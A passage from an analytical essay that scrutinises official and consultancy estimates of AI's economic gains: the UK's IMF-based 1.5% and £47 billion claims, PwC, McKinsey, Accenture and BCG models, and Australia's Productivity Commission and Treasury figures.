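The yearly figure also depends on when the gains arrive. Tavares writes that they arrive "primarily in the first decade", and 1.5% a year is correct only if nearly all of them do. If the 16% took 17 years to arrive, it would be worth 0.9% a year. Over 34 years, the length of the historical period the economists copied, it would be worth 0.4% a year.

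Tavares attributes the UK's large gains to its digital infrastructure, skilled workforce, innovation and regulation. Rockall and colleagues list none of these among the parameters for their main model. Li and colleagues call their chapter's growth scenarios indicative because uncertainty is high. The chapter's online annex, IMF (2024), gives methods for the other six scenarios but none for AI.

### Reconstructing the £47 billion

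The government's press release does not show how it calculated its second figure, "up to an average £47 billion" a year over a decade. The calculation below is a reconstruction, and the Treasury may have used a different method.

UK GDP was about £2.9 trillion at the time. The table shows what an extra 1.5% a year for ten years would be worth in an economy of that size.

| Way of counting the gain | Amount |
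|---|---|
| Gain in the first year | £44 billion |
| Gain in the tenth year | £465 billion |
| One-tenth of the tenth-year gain | £47 billion |
| Average yearly gain over the decade | £250 billion |
| Total gain over the decade | £2.5 trillion |

Dividing the tenth-year gain by ten gives the government's figure of £47 billion. Averaging 1.5% of each year's GDP over the decade gives about the same figure, if GDP would grow by 1.5% a year anyway. Both calculations include each year's new gain only in the year it arrives, and leave out its continuation in later years. If AI makes the economy £44 billion larger in the first year, the economy is still at least £44 billion larger in the second, before that year's new gain is added.

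If this reconstruction is right, the £47 billion is the average amount by which the gain *rises* each year. Most people would read it as the average size of the gain, which is more than five times as large. The government's two figures therefore err in opposite directions, because the 1.5 points come from an optimistic scenario and the £47 billion greatly understates that scenario's value.

The two errors roughly cancel out for anyone who reads the £47 billion in the ordinary way, as an average annual gain. To produce that gain, AI would need to add only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, which is in line with the IMF's more cautious later estimates for the UK.

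### Later IMF estimates

Bellon and colleagues cite a range of 0.1% to 0.5% a year for British TFP, which comes from a 2025 estimate by Misch and colleagues at the IMF. That estimate covers about five years and applies Hulten's theorem to measures of each occupation's exposure to AI. It includes no investment response, so it should be compared with the TFP figure in the 2024 upper scenario, 0.4% a year, which falls within the range. Much of the apparent fall from 1.5% to 0.5% or less comes from switching from output to TFP.

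*The Global Impact of AI*, by another IMF team (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), models the whole world. AI's effect in the model varies with each country's mix of industries, its readiness to use the technology and its access to data and AI systems. The team finds that AI will widen income gaps between countries. This is consistent with Tavares's box, which puts many emerging economies' potential gains at less than half the UK's.

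Bellon and colleagues modelled the UK again in July 2026, using a model developed from the 2024 one. Rockall worked on both. In the new baseline, AI raises TFP by 1.4% and output by 8% after ten years. This adds about 0.8 percentage points to annual output growth, roughly half of what ministers had quoted.

| IMF estimate for the UK | TFP, per year | Output, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, lower scenario | small | 0.9% |
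| 2024, upper scenario | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Misch and colleagues, 2025 | 0.1–0.5% | not estimated |
| Bellon and colleagues, first five years | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Bellon and colleagues, first ten years | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Bellon and colleagues describe their TFP gain as consistent with the estimate by Misch and colleagues. The totals are consistent, since 1.4% is near the middle of the 0.5% to 2.5% that the earlier range implies. But their gain takes ten years to arrive and the earlier one takes five, so their yearly rate is near the bottom of the range.

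Capital deepening accounts for more than four-fifths of the gain, an even larger share than in 2024. Bellon and colleagues warn that some of this "investment" will consist of services bought from foreign AI companies, and that the output figure overstates what Britain itself produces by that amount.

They also convert output into pounds, which allows a direct comparison with the government's £47 billion. They value a loss of 2.72% of output at about £82 billion a year, which implies a GDP of about £3 trillion. At the same rate, their 8% gain would be worth about £240 billion in the tenth year. That is about five times the government's figure, even though the IMF's newer estimate of 8% is half its old one.

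### What changed in the 2026 model

In the 2024 simulation, firms adopt AI wherever it can do the work. In the 2026 model, they also compare the cost of adopting it for each task with the wages they would save. This cost includes buying AI, fitting it into the firm's systems and hiring people who can do that. It falls in a straight line to 20% of its starting level over 17 years, so more tasks become worth automating.

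Bellon and colleagues use Acemoglu's figure of 27% for AI's saving per task, although they list among its sources the programmer experiment that he left out. They again model the shift from labour to capital on the UK's experience from 1980 to 2014, but they put the rise in capital's share at about 10 percentage points, compared with 5.5 in the IMF's earlier simulation.

The assumed shift to capital is nearly twice as large as before, so the lower output figure does not show that IMF economists have become more pessimistic about AI. The drop probably has more to do with two other changes. The new baseline does not include a general productivity gain set to produce a chosen growth rate, and after ten years the economy is still seven years from its steady state.

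The new baseline is still conditional, because it assumes that the government has already solved Britain's wider problems with planning, energy costs and finance for growing companies. Bellon and colleagues report that the UK has the highest electricity prices in the G7 and that some data centres face waits of up to five years for a grid connection. They say their results are a way to compare policies and should not be read as a forecast.

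#### Regulation

In the regulation scenario, uncertainty about the rules stops firms from using AI for some tasks even when it would be profitable. Bellon and colleagues assume that this holds back 20% of potential adoption. If AI could profitably do 100 tasks under clear rules, firms use it for only 80. Reform closes half of the gap, so firms use AI for 90 tasks. The other half remains because of rules that provide justified protection, such as requiring a doctor to take responsibility for a diagnosis. After ten years the reform adds 1.7 percentage points to output.

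The 20% is weakly supported. It comes from a survey by the accounting firm PwC in which just over a fifth of executives worldwide said that compliance requirements greatly limited their organisation's use of AI. That measures how many executives feel constrained, not how much AI adoption their firms have given up. The survey also asked about compliance in general, while the reform would mainly clear up uncertainty.

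The comparison between policies is more convincing than the size of the gain. Bellon and colleagues also model a subsidy that cuts adoption costs by 9.5%, which raises TFP as much as the reform does after five years. By year ten, the reform adds 0.35 percentage points to TFP and the subsidy adds 0.26. Once AI is cheap, a percentage cut in its price saves firms little, and a lower price doesn't persuade them to automate tasks they are afraid to automate.

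#### Skills

The skills scenario deals with a shortage of specialists who can build AI into a firm's work. Their pay makes up 30% of the cost of adoption at the start:

*adoption cost = technology cost × (0.7 + 0.3 × specialists' pay)*

Pay starts at 1 in this formula. As more firms compete for the same specialists, the term in brackets rises to 1.15 after five years and about 1.3 after ten, which implies that specialists' pay rises by half after five years and doubles after ten. The policy halves this premium through training and immigration, which makes adoption about 12% cheaper in year ten and adds 1.6 percentage points to output. This would take 43% more specialists.

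The size of the benefit depends on the assumption that the number of specialists does not grow to meet demand unless the government acts. That seems too pessimistic for ten years in which their pay doubles, since many people would retrain without help. If they did, the policy would add less than estimated, but the baseline gain from AI would be larger.

Bellon and colleagues report that the two policies together could increase the output gain from AI by two-thirds. Their separate effects add up to an increase of 63% after five years but only 41% after ten, so the claim seems to describe the five-year gain, unless the policies strongly reinforce each other. Even if the increase were two-thirds in year ten, the output gain would be 13%, or about 1.25% a year, so the IMF's current model does not reach 1.5 points a year within a decade with both policies succeeding.

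#### The price of foreign AI

The results are sensitive to costs. British firms depend heavily on American AI companies, so Bellon and colleagues also ask what would happen if foreign AI became more expensive to adopt. A 25% surcharge cuts the output gain after five years from 3.3% to 0.5%, which is the £82 billion loss. A British alternative that was 90% as effective would recover about half of that.

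A 25% surcharge can do so much damage because adoption costs fall slowly in the model. After five years they are still about 76% of their starting level. The surcharge raises them to 96%, roughly where they stood after one year, when hardly any tasks were worth automating. Bellon and colleagues report that the price of using AI models has been falling by about 90% a year, but the cost of reorganising a firm falls much more slowly, so their schedule may still be reasonable. If adoption costs fall faster than they assume, a surcharge will matter less and the gains will arrive sooner.

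### Quoting an upper scenario as an ambition

Ministers can defend the 1.5 points as an ambition. A government trying to raise adoption needs to know what full adoption might be worth, which a central forecast would not show. The press release stated that the figure was a ceiling and depended on full adoption, and the figure is only a little above the OECD's fastest scenario for the UK. Borrowing plans did not have to rely on it, because the independent Office for Budget Responsibility forms its own view of AI when it forecasts the public finances.

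The ambition may also become more realistic with time. The 27% saving per task comes from experiments published in 2023, and AI systems have become far more capable since then. Bellon and colleagues consider their long-run estimates conservative because the model holds today's economic structure fixed, which leaves out some of the ways AI could transform it.

But an ambition should still describe the outcome correctly. The press release gave the 1.5 points as a reason to expect "more money in the pockets of working people". In the scenario that produces them, low-income workers' total income rises by 2% and high-income workers' by almost 14%, partly because better-paid people own more of the capital. In the lower scenario, low-income workers' incomes fall by 2%. The government could also have quoted the full range of 0.9% to 1.5%, which would still have sounded impressive and would have shown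 that the IMF had considered more than one outcome.

The defence is weakest when somebody asks for a forecast. In July 2025, Lord Livermore answered a question, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, about what assessment the government had made of the effect of businesses' AI adoption on growth. He gave the IMF's upper scenario without assessing how likely it was. The science department's later range of £55 billion to £140 billion for 2030 also covers investment in data, but it is a better kind of answer because it has a date, a low end and a central estimate. The IMF's 2026 baseline would be worth about £98 billion after five years, which falls within that range.

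## Consultancy models quoted in national strategies

The White House's 2016 report on the economics of AI and automation did not quantify the gains, as PwC's *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018) notes in its review of earlier work. Consulting firms supplied estimates instead, and governments have quoted them ever since. Some of these firms use general-equilibrium models much like the IMF's. As with the IMF's 1.5 points, much of the result often depends on numbers the economists chose before running the model.

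### PwC's 14%

PwC estimates that AI could make the world economy up to 14% ($15.7 trillion) larger in 2030 than it would otherwise be. Its model uses the Global Trade Analysis Project (GTAP), a database of what industries in 140 countries buy from and sell to one another. To keep the model manageable, PwC merged the countries into seven regions and the industries into seven sectors.

The model calculates how a change spreads through the economy. When AI makes firms more profitable, for example, competitors enter the market, prices fall, people buy more and trade shifts between regions. PwC's economists separately estimated how much AI improves productivity and products, then entered those estimates into the model.

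| Input | How PwC set it |
|---|---|
| Effect of AI on productivity | The past effect of software, computers and machinery, 1997–2015 |
| Jobs that AI replaces by 2030 | All occupations with a predicted automation probability above 70% |
| Value of personalised products | A survey of what consumers would pay for them |
| Value of better products | The judgement of PwC's own economists |
| Speed of adoption | An S-shaped curve, slower in regions that score lower on an innovation index |

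Nobody had long-run data on firms' use of AI, so PwC estimated its effect on productivity using the amount of software, databases, computer hardware and machinery per worker as a stand-in. It found that a 1% increase in this amount raised labour productivity by about 0.5% in the United States, 0.2% in the UK and 0.9% in China. It then multiplied these effects by the amount of AI it expected firms to buy. The calculation therefore assumes that AI will affect productivity in the same way as earlier computers and machines.

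When PwC compared regions, it found that the GDP gains from productivity were "mostly driven by the size of the inputs", although the gains are much smaller than the inputs. In North America, a 57% direct effect on labour productivity raises GDP by only 6.7%. The gap is probably partly because the 57% measures output per remaining worker, after AI has replaced many of the others.

More than half of the gain in 2030, $9.1 trillion, comes from better products. PwC's specialists listed about 300 uses of AI and scored each from 1 to 5 for how much it would personalise products, improve them or save customers time. PwC converted the personalisation scores into economic quantities using a Deloitte survey, which implied that people would pay 25% more on average for a personalised product. It found little research on quality, so it asked its own UK economists for the lowest effect that seemed reasonable.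 In the model, better products raise profits, higher profits attract new firms, and the added competition lowers prices.

PwC assumes that new firms will be able to enter markets as easily as they do today. It acknowledges that the assumption could fail if a few firms keep exclusive control of data, a concern similar to Aghion and Bunel's about large technology companies. This caveat matters more to PwC's estimate than to most others because so much of the consumer gain depends on new firms.

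PwC's 14% includes gains from better products, which the task-based formula and the IMF's simulations of the UK leave out, so comparing it with their results is misleading. In PwC's model, productivity alone makes the world economy 5.8% larger, which adds about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. In Northern Europe, the region for which PwC used British productivity data, productivity accounts for only 2.3 points of a 9.9% gain. That is roughly 0.2 points a year, less than in the OECD's slowest scenario for the UK. Most of PwC's estimate for this region therefore depends on optimistic assumptions about better products.

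PwC also tested what would happen if some of its assumptions were wrong. If firms took until 2040 to reach the level of adoption it expected in 2030, the gain in 2030 would be 9.8%. If adoption started later and then caught up, it would be 12.5%. If the effect on product quality were 35% smaller, it would be 13.3%, so the input with the weakest evidence has little effect on the estimate. PwC did not vary the estimated effect of computers on productivity, which it considered more robust. The tests therefore don't show what would happen if AI differs from earlier technology.

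A government should also check whether the model covers its own country. PwC's $15.7 trillion estimate assumes no AI adoption in India, Africa or Oceania, because PwC had too little data to model it there. In the simulation, these places gain only by trading with countries that do adopt AI.

### McKinsey's 1.2% a year

In September 2018 the McKinsey Global Institute, McKinsey's research arm, estimated that AI could add about $13 trillion to world output by 2030, or about 1.2% a year. McKinsey's *The potential value of AI* outlines the method. The researchers treated the firms already using AI, and how well they were doing, as a guide to what other businesses would do, then subtracted the effects of competition and the costs of the transition.

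Subtracting the effect of competition is important because firms often gain at each other's expense. If a retailer uses AI to win customers from its rivals, its sales rise, but the country may produce no more than before. Including transition costs is also useful because the task-based formula leaves them out.

The model calculates the combined effect of many firms' decisions, but it assumes that early adopters are representative of the rest. Firms that expect to gain the most have the strongest reason to adopt first. If early adopters raise their productivity by 20% and later ones by only 5%, a projection based on the early adopters will be too high. The projection could also be too low, because later adopters get better and cheaper AI.

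McKinsey has since offered governments a simpler way to make an estimate for their own country.

1. List the uses of AI that matter most in each sector.
2. Use benchmarks to estimate how much these uses would raise a typical company's operating profit.
3. Apply that percentage to the whole sector, convert it into value added, and add up the sectors.

In McKinsey's example, AI raises profits by 10% in a manufacturing sector with $10 billion in profit and $20 billion in value added. The extra $1 billion in profit raises value added by 5%.

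The last step works only if the extra profit is new output. If the manufacturers earn the extra $1 billion by employing fewer maintenance workers, profits rise by $1 billion and wages fall by $1 billion. Value added consists mostly of wages and profits, so it stays at $20 billion. If the manufacturers instead spend less on an outside contractor, their own value added rises but the contractor's falls. In both cases the country produces more only once the maintenance workers are producing something else. The three steps include no check that this happens, and they omit the deductions for competition and transition costs that McKinsey made in 2018.

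Using this method, McKinsey estimates $150 billion of "potential value" in the six Gulf states, with gains of 23% in the public sector of the United Arab Emirates and 32% in Bahraini manufacturing. These figures are what AI could be worth if it worked as well across a whole sector as in the benchmark companies, and they don't include an adoption rate.

### From the consultancy to the strategy

Accenture made the boldest early claim. According to PwC's comparison of rival studies, Accenture expected AI to double economic growth rates by 2035. It adapted a growth model by the economist Robin Hanson and treated AI as a new factor of production alongside labour and capital. It assumed that AI would reach half of its technical potential for replacing labour, that employment would stay constant in the long run, and that adoption would depend on each country's capacity to absorb new technology.

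Accenture projected that US growth would be 4.6% with AI instead of 2.6% without it, and that output would be 35% larger in 2035. That growth rate is 77% higher, so "double" overstates even Accenture's own figures. Only 3.8 points of the 35% came from TFP, the gain that the task-based formula measures. Almost all the rest came from AI as a new factor of production, which would replace labour or make existing workers and equipment more productive.

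Ireland's 2021 national AI strategy, *AI – Here for Good*, repeated the claim that AI could double Irish economic growth by 2035. An article in The Conversation objected that the strategy did not explain whose growth this was or how it would happen. Whose growth it is matters especially in Ireland, because the profits of foreign multinationals make up a large share of Irish GDP. The claim probably comes from Accenture, which gave the same figure and date. To judge the figure, readers need to know the assumptions about AI's technical potential and constant employment.

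McKinsey's research reached officials more directly, because the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, also published it as an issue paper, *Assessing the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). A strategy that cites the ITU for the paper's estimate therefore seems to rely on an independent public body, although McKinsey made the calculation.

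The £400 billion figure in the UK's action plan came from a report that Public First wrote for Google, which sells AI.

| Official document | Claim | Origin | Horizon | Assumption a reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish strategy, 2021 | Growth could double | Probably Accenture | 2035 | AI reaches half of its technical potential for replacing labour |
| ITU issue paper, 2018 | 1.2% a year | McKinsey | 2030 | Other firms follow the early adopters |
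| UK action plan, 2025 | £400 billion | Public First, for Google | 2030 | The "right conditions", including wide use by workers |

### What the 2030 estimates implied by now

PwC's and McKinsey's estimates run to 2030, so most of the period has passed. PwC expected the productivity gains to come early. In its main scenario they level off worldwide after about 2025 and peak in North America around then. If AI had made world output about 5.8% larger by 2025, it must have added roughly 0.7 percentage points to annual growth since 2017. The figure for North America is at least 0.8. McKinsey's 1.2% a year would have made the world economy about 10% larger by the end of 2026 if the gains had arrived evenly, and less if they started slowly.

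Gains of this size would be hard to find in the official statistics, which show the G7's labour productivity growing by only 0.6% a year in the decade to 2023.

PwC's *Economic impact of AI by 2030* describes its results as the potential "size of the economic prize", not as direct estimates of future growth. One reason it gives is that the model changes only AI and holds everything else as expected, so a trade war, a financial crisis or a jump in commodity prices could hide the gain.

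The other reason is that PwC's baseline assumes technology would otherwise improve at its historical average rate, which already includes the effect of earlier inventions such as computers. Suppose productivity has been growing by 1.5% a year, but older technologies come to support growth of only 0.7%. If AI adds 0.8 points, growth stays at 1.5%. The statistics would show no acceleration, even though AI had contributed as much as PwC expected. PwC says it is very difficult to tell how much AI will add to average growth and how much it will only help to sustain it.

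This makes PwC's figure difficult to disprove, but the same defence would apply to almost any estimate, including one twice as large. It also makes the figure much less useful to a government, because a finance ministry cannot add 14% to its forecast if some of that 14% may already be included.

PwC's inputs are easier to test than its result. It predicted that between 23% and 76% of jobs in North America and Europe, depending on the industry, would be at high risk of automation by 2030, and it assumed that firms would automate those jobs. If people still do most of them in 2030, the productivity estimate will have rested on a wrong assumption about AI's effects, whatever has happened to GDP.

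PwC's estimate could also turn out to be right for the wrong reasons, if the growth comes from technology it didn't model. PwC left out any technology that nobody had conceived of by the time of its study, and warned that later waves of AI were beyond its scope. It based its forecasts on software and industrial machinery, several years before chatbots like ChatGPT came into general use. Slow growth up to 2023 is therefore weak evidence about what today's AI systems will add by 2030.

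### BCG's £1 trillion for the UK

In June 2026, the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) published a newer estimate that AI could add between £400 billion and £1 trillion to the UK economy over ten years (Ruparel, Rulf and colleagues, 2026, *The UK’s £1 Trillion AI Opportunity Depends on Getting Adoption Right*). The paper distinguishes broad adoption, in which firms use off-the-shelf tools such as chatbots, from deep adoption, in which they use specialised or custom tools and reorganise work around them.

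BCG's *AI Productivity Model Methodology Note* gives the formula, which adapts the OECD's sector-by-sector method:

*TFP gain in a sector = productivity gain per AI user × exposure × increase in adoption*

BCG calculates this for 19 sectors and adds up the results, weighted by each sector's share of the economy. It then multiplies the total by about 1.75 to convert TFP into labour productivity, and applies the resulting percentage to UK output.

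BCG's ten-year totals are the sum of the gains in each year from 2027 to 2036. Under its adoption curve, each total is about 5.1 times the gain in 2036, so the yearly amounts in the final column are calculated by dividing the totals by 5.1.

| Scenario | Sectors with deep adoption | Labour productivity, points a year | Ten-year total | Gain in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0 | 0.3 | £400 billion | about £80 billion |
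| Targeted deep | 6 | 0.7 | £900 billion | about £175 billion |
| Broader deep | 12 | 0.8 | £1 trillion | about £195 billion |

The £1 trillion therefore implies a smaller gain in the tenth year than the roughly £240 billion in the IMF's 2026 baseline. BCG's £400 billion, which is the total for a decade, is easy to confuse with Public First's £400 billion, which is an amount per year.

#### What drives the spread

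The difference between the three scenarios comes entirely from two inputs, the productivity gain per user and exposure. The third input, adoption, rises from 8% to 76% of firms in every scenario.

When a sector moves from broad to deep adoption, BCG counts more workers as exposed, reasoning that custom tools can help with tasks that off-the-shelf tools cannot. It also assumes a larger gain per user in sectors where it found strong evidence of one, naming computing, finance and professional services. It keeps the gain per user the same in other sectors.

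All three of those sectors are in the first group of six, which accounts for about £500 billion of the £600 billion difference between the lowest and highest scenarios. Extending deep adoption to six more sectors, including manufacturing and retail, adds only about £100 billion. This suggests that the estimate depends most on the gain from custom tools in a few office-based industries, although exposure rises in those industries too.

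BCG's two documents define exposure differently. The International Labour Organization sorts exposed occupations into four levels. In the method note, broad adoption covers the top two levels and deep adoption covers the top three. Ruparel and colleagues write that broad adoption also covers the top three. If they are right, exposure is the same in every scenario, and the whole difference in results between scenarios comes from the productivity gain per user. The note's version fits the results better, since moving manufacturing and retail to deep adoption would otherwise add little or nothing.

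#### How firm the inputs are

To estimate the productivity gain, BCG drew on more than 175 sources, including experiments and its own client projects, and accepted 90 results. It averaged the results for each assumption. Where a source gave a range, BCG used the upper limit, which raises the averages. Where it had no good evidence about a sector, it assumed a gain of 15%, the average of 15 results that ran from 2.5% to 45.9%. BCG is therefore more cautious in much of the economy than the OECD economists, who use 30% in every sector.

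The adoption figures mix two definitions. BCG starts from 8%, the share of UK firms that process data with machine learning, because this resembles the kind of use that raises productivity. About 35% of firms use AI in some form. BCG based its adoption curve on the spread of the internet among British businesses, and a firm with an internet connection may have done very little to reorganise its work. If the curve started at 35%, adoption would reach about 88% by 2036, an increase of 53 percentage points instead of 68, and the gain in 2036 would be about a fifth smaller. Starting at 35% seems better for the broad scenario, which is about off-the-shelf tools that many firms already have.

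The formula also assumes that when a firm adopts AI, all its exposed workers use it. Ruparel and colleagues report that in 77% of the firms using AI, fewer than half the staff use it. But large firms adopt AI more often than small ones, so the share of firms that have adopted AI understates the share of workers whose employer has adopted it.

BCG's multiplier of 1.75 comes from Acemoglu's labour share of 57%. A low labour share reduces the gain in Acemoglu's formula, but BCG uses the share only to convert total factor productivity into labour productivity, which makes the gain larger when the share is low. The conversion describes how investment responds across the whole economy, so the usual economy-wide share of 67% would be a better choice. Using 67% would reduce the £1 trillion estimate to about £850 billion.

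BCG calls its estimates conservative because they include only what AI can do now. That is a good argument, given how quickly AI systems have improved, and the results are lower than those in the OECD scenarios that assume better AI. But BCG also assumes that firms will adopt AI as fast as they adopted the internet and that workers will put all the time they save to productive use, and it leaves out adjustment costs. BCG states in the note that the model "is not a GDP forecast". The article's title gives only the highest of the three results, the one a minister or journalist is most likely to repeat.

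### Access to firms and an interest in the answer

Consultancies have information that academic economists usually lack. BCG used 90 results, compared with two or three experiments for Acemoglu and for Aghion and Bunel, and could set different values for different sectors. Its consultants have also worked inside companies that reorganised themselves around AI, a subject on which there are few published experiments. A government deciding which industries to support needs this kind of detail, which a single national percentage does not provide.

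The same firms sell advice on adopting AI. BCG cites its experience of "hundreds of AI transformations", and its main conclusion is that the government should aim for the deep adoption that its consultants help companies achieve. PwC writes that it uses its research to help clients get ahead of their competitors. Successful projects are more likely to become case studies than failed ones, so an average of client cases will probably be too high even if every case is accurate. One of BCG's examples is the consumer goods company Reckitt, where AI tools reduced the time spent on some routine marketing tasks by "up to 90%".

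The Conversation makes a broader version of this objection, arguing that governments have adopted the enthusiasm of companies, such as Google, whose business depends on AI. It also argued in 2021 that firms avoided AI because it made little business sense, but adoption has grown since then, which weakens that part of the case.

However, a commercial interest in AI does not always lead to a high estimate. Facebook paid for one of the earliest estimates, a 2016 study by the consultancy Analysis Group, which put AI's contribution at between $149 billion and $295 billion a year over a decade. That was less than half a percent of world output, far below what PwC, McKinsey and Accenture later estimated. BCG's range for the UK is also lower than the OECD's, although the OECD does not sell AI services.

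BCG's interest in the result is therefore a reason to examine its inputs more closely, especially those only BCG can see. Its note names four of the experiments it used but does not list the 90 results or identify which came from its own clients. The productivity gain from deep adoption probably relies on client cases more than any other input does, and it raises the estimate from £400 billion to £1 trillion. BCG could answer much of the objection by publishing those results individually, along with the projects that failed.

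## Calculations by public bodies in Australia and France

Australia's Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the government on economic policy, published the inputs and equations behind its A$116 billion estimate, so outsiders can reproduce the calculation. The Commission started from Acemoglu's calculation and changed two inputs, which more than quadrupled the result.

### Where the A$26 billion and the A$116 billion came from

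The Productivity Commission compared seven published estimates, none of them for Australia. Five came from the OECD, the IMF, Goldman Sachs, Acemoglu, and Aghion and Bunel. The economist Antonin Bergeaud made the sixth, for the European Union. Chui and colleagues at McKinsey made the seventh by adding up the benefits of particular uses of AI in each industry.

| Study | Economy | Gain over ten years | Measure |
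|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | United States | 0.53% | TFP |
| Misch and colleagues | European Union | 1.1% (in five years) | TFP |
| Bergeaud | European Union | 2.9% | TFP |
| Filippucci and colleagues | Canada | 5.7% | TFP |
| Aghion and Bunel | United States | 6.8% | TFP |
| Chui and colleagues | United States | 3–7% | Labour productivity |
| Briggs and Kodnani | United States | 15% | Labour productivity |

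The Commission says the literature predicts TFP gains of 0.5% to 13%. The 13% comes from Aghion and Bunel's comparison with electricity and computers, which used data on labour productivity, so it does not belong in a range for TFP. With Australia's labour share, a 13% gain in labour productivity would convert to a TFP gain of about 7%, close to what Aghion and Bunel get from their formula.

The A$26 billion is what a gain of 0.5%, the lowest in the literature, would be worth in Australia. The A$116 billion is the value of the Commission's own estimate, which it describes as a gain of "at least" 2.3%. The Commission did not present the two figures as the ends of a range. If it had also converted Aghion and Bunel's 6.8% into dollars, the highest figure would have been about A$340 billion.

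### Two changes to Acemoglu's inputs

Acemoglu's estimate of 0.53% is lower than his better-known 0.66% because it allows for tasks that are hard for AI to learn. He assumes that AI saves 27% of labour costs in easy tasks, which make up 73% of the total, and 7% in hard ones, for an average saving of 21.5%. Labour accounts for 53.5% of costs, so affected work becomes 11.5% more productive. Multiplying this by the 4.6% of the economy that AI affects gives 0.53%.

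The Commission kept the 21.5% saving and the assumption that 20% of tasks are exposed to AI. It raised the adoption rate from 23% to 70% and allowed AI to save capital as well as labour.

**Adoption.** The Commission assumed that half of AI use would involve systems built for a single firm and half would involve ready-made products. For custom systems, it used Aghion and Bunel's projection that 50% of exposed tasks will be profitable to automate within ten years. For ready-made products, it used 90%, because Svanberg and colleagues found that 88% of tasks would already be profitable to automate if one system could serve the whole United States. The average of the two rates is 70%.

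The Commission assumed that AI saves only labour in half of the cases and both labour and capital in the other half, since a programmer who finishes sooner also frees up a laptop and a desk. The OECD economists give the same reason for leaving out the labour share. The average gain in affected work rises to 16.4%.

The rest is multiplication:

*20% exposure × 70% adoption × 16.4% gain in affected work ≈ 2.3% TFP gain*

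*2.3% ÷ 0.53 (labour's share of income) ≈ 4.3% labour productivity gain*

*4.3% of A$2.67 trillion ≈ A$116 billion a year*

The calculation uses Australian figures for the labour share and the size of the economy, but the exposure, the cost saving and the evidence on profitability come from research on other countries, mainly the United States. Converting TFP to labour productivity involves dividing by the labour share. At Australia's 53%, each point of TFP becomes 1.9 points of labour productivity, compared with 1.5 points if labour earned two-thirds of income.

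The table below shows how far the result moves when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Change to the Commission's calculation | TFP gain | Yearly gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.3% | A$116 billion |
| Firms use only custom systems | 1.6% | A$83 billion |
| Firms use only ready-made products | 3.0% | A$149 billion |
| AI saves only labour | 1.6% | A$80 billion |
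| AI always saves capital too | 3.0% | A$152 billion |
| Adoption reaches 40% | 1.3% | A$66 billion |
| Labour earns two-thirds of income | 2.5% | A$100 billion |

Both fifty-fifty splits are assumptions, and the Commission calls the second a "conservative middle-ground". Every change in the table moves the result by more than 10%. The scenarios from the consultancy EY (2026) look very narrow by comparison, since its low and high cases put AI's productivity gains only 10% below and above its central estimate.

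### Is A$116 billion a minimum?

Adoption accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between Acemoglu's result and the Commission's, so the Commission's claim of "at least" depends mostly on its 70% adoption figure. The Commission supports this figure by noting that a subscription to a good chatbot costs around A$40 a month. Each 1% rise in the average Australian worker's productivity is worth A$150 a month, so almost any useful tool pays for itself.

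However, the subscription is only part of what a firm spends on AI. It leaves out integration work and specialist staff, which the IMF's 2026 model of the UK includes. Firms also fail to adopt profitable technologies. The Commission reports that Australian businesses seem to be adopting AI more slowly than those abroad, and that only 33% of firms with fewer than five employees had adopted it in early 2025. Its formula includes no delay for these costs or for slow adoption. If adoption reached 40%, as in the OECD economists' 2024 high scenario, the gain would be a little over half the supposed minimum.

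The other inputs are cautious because they reflect what early AI models could do. The Commission cites newer research in which later models improved the quality of complex legal work. So 2.3% is a reasonable minimum for the gain AI could profitably produce in Australia within ten years, but a less reliable minimum for the gain Australian firms will have achieved by then.

### What the Commission put first

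The Commission announced in the press release for its 2025 interim report that AI would likely add "more than $116 billion". The Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, welcomed the estimate and called AI a "game-changer", as Rintoul reported in *AI is a 'Game-Changer'*. The executive summary of the final report, released in December 2025, gives the percentages and mentions "considerable uncertainty". The dollar figures come later, in a box that describes them as a "back of the envelope estimate".

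The Commission's new estimate could easily be confused with one it had quoted in an earlier submission on AI. That estimate, by Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body, was that generative AI could add "up to $115 billion" by 2030. The new figure is almost identical, but it is a minimum for the mid-2030s rather than a maximum for 2030.

The Commission says that weak competition, slow adoption and the movement of workers into less productive sectors could all reduce the gain. New kinds of economic activity could increase it, as could cheaper supplies for industries that buy from the ones using AI. Some of the benefit may also never be counted in GDP. The Commission cites research finding that properly counting free digital content would have added 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth between 2005 and 2015.

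It also acknowledges that it could not estimate what its recommended approach to AI regulation would add. It did estimate that its proposals on data sharing, privacy rules and digital financial reporting could together raise labour productivity by 0.5%, or A$13 billion a year, which is about a ninth of the A$116 billion.

### The Treasury's 1.2%

The Australian Treasury publishes a long-range projection of the economy and the budget every few years. The latest, *Intergenerational Report 2026*, released on 21 September 2026, calls AI "a defining influence on the economy over the next 40 years" and covers it in the first chapter. The report projects that GDP will grow by an average of 2% a year until 2065–66, compared with 3% over the past 40 years, and that the budget deficit will reach 1.8% of GDP.

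These projections assume that labour productivity will grow by 1.2% a year. In The Point's *The Intergenerational Report has found its shiny new toy*, Greg Jericho traces this figure to a 30-year average and notes that the first report, in 2002, assumed 1.5%. The Treasury was already using 1.2% before it wrote the AI chapter. According to Shepparton News, its officials told a Senate hearing earlier in 2026 that the budget had at best strengthened their confidence in that number.

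Over 40 years, growth of 1.2% a year raises output per hour by 61%, while growth of 0.8% raises it by 38%. The Treasury expects real GDP per person to rise 59% by 2065, from A$99,200 to A$157,300 (Switzer, 2026). The 1.2% rate accounts for nearly all of this projected rise in living standards.

#### How much of the 1.2% is AI?

Commentators disagree widely about how much of the growth comes from AI. Switzer writes of getting "1.2% productivity growth from AI", which implies that AI supplied all of it. That cannot be right if the number is a 30-year average, because most of those years came before firms used AI on any scale. Bill Browne, a programme director at the Australia Institute think tank, writes in The New Daily's *Govt is hyping artificial intelligence, but its figures tell another story* (2026) that AI accounts for "only a fraction".

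The Productivity Commission estimates a gain of 4.3% over ten years, or about 0.4 percentage points a year. If the 1.2% includes a gain of that size, AI accounts for about a third of it, and productivity would grow by about 0.8% a year without AI.

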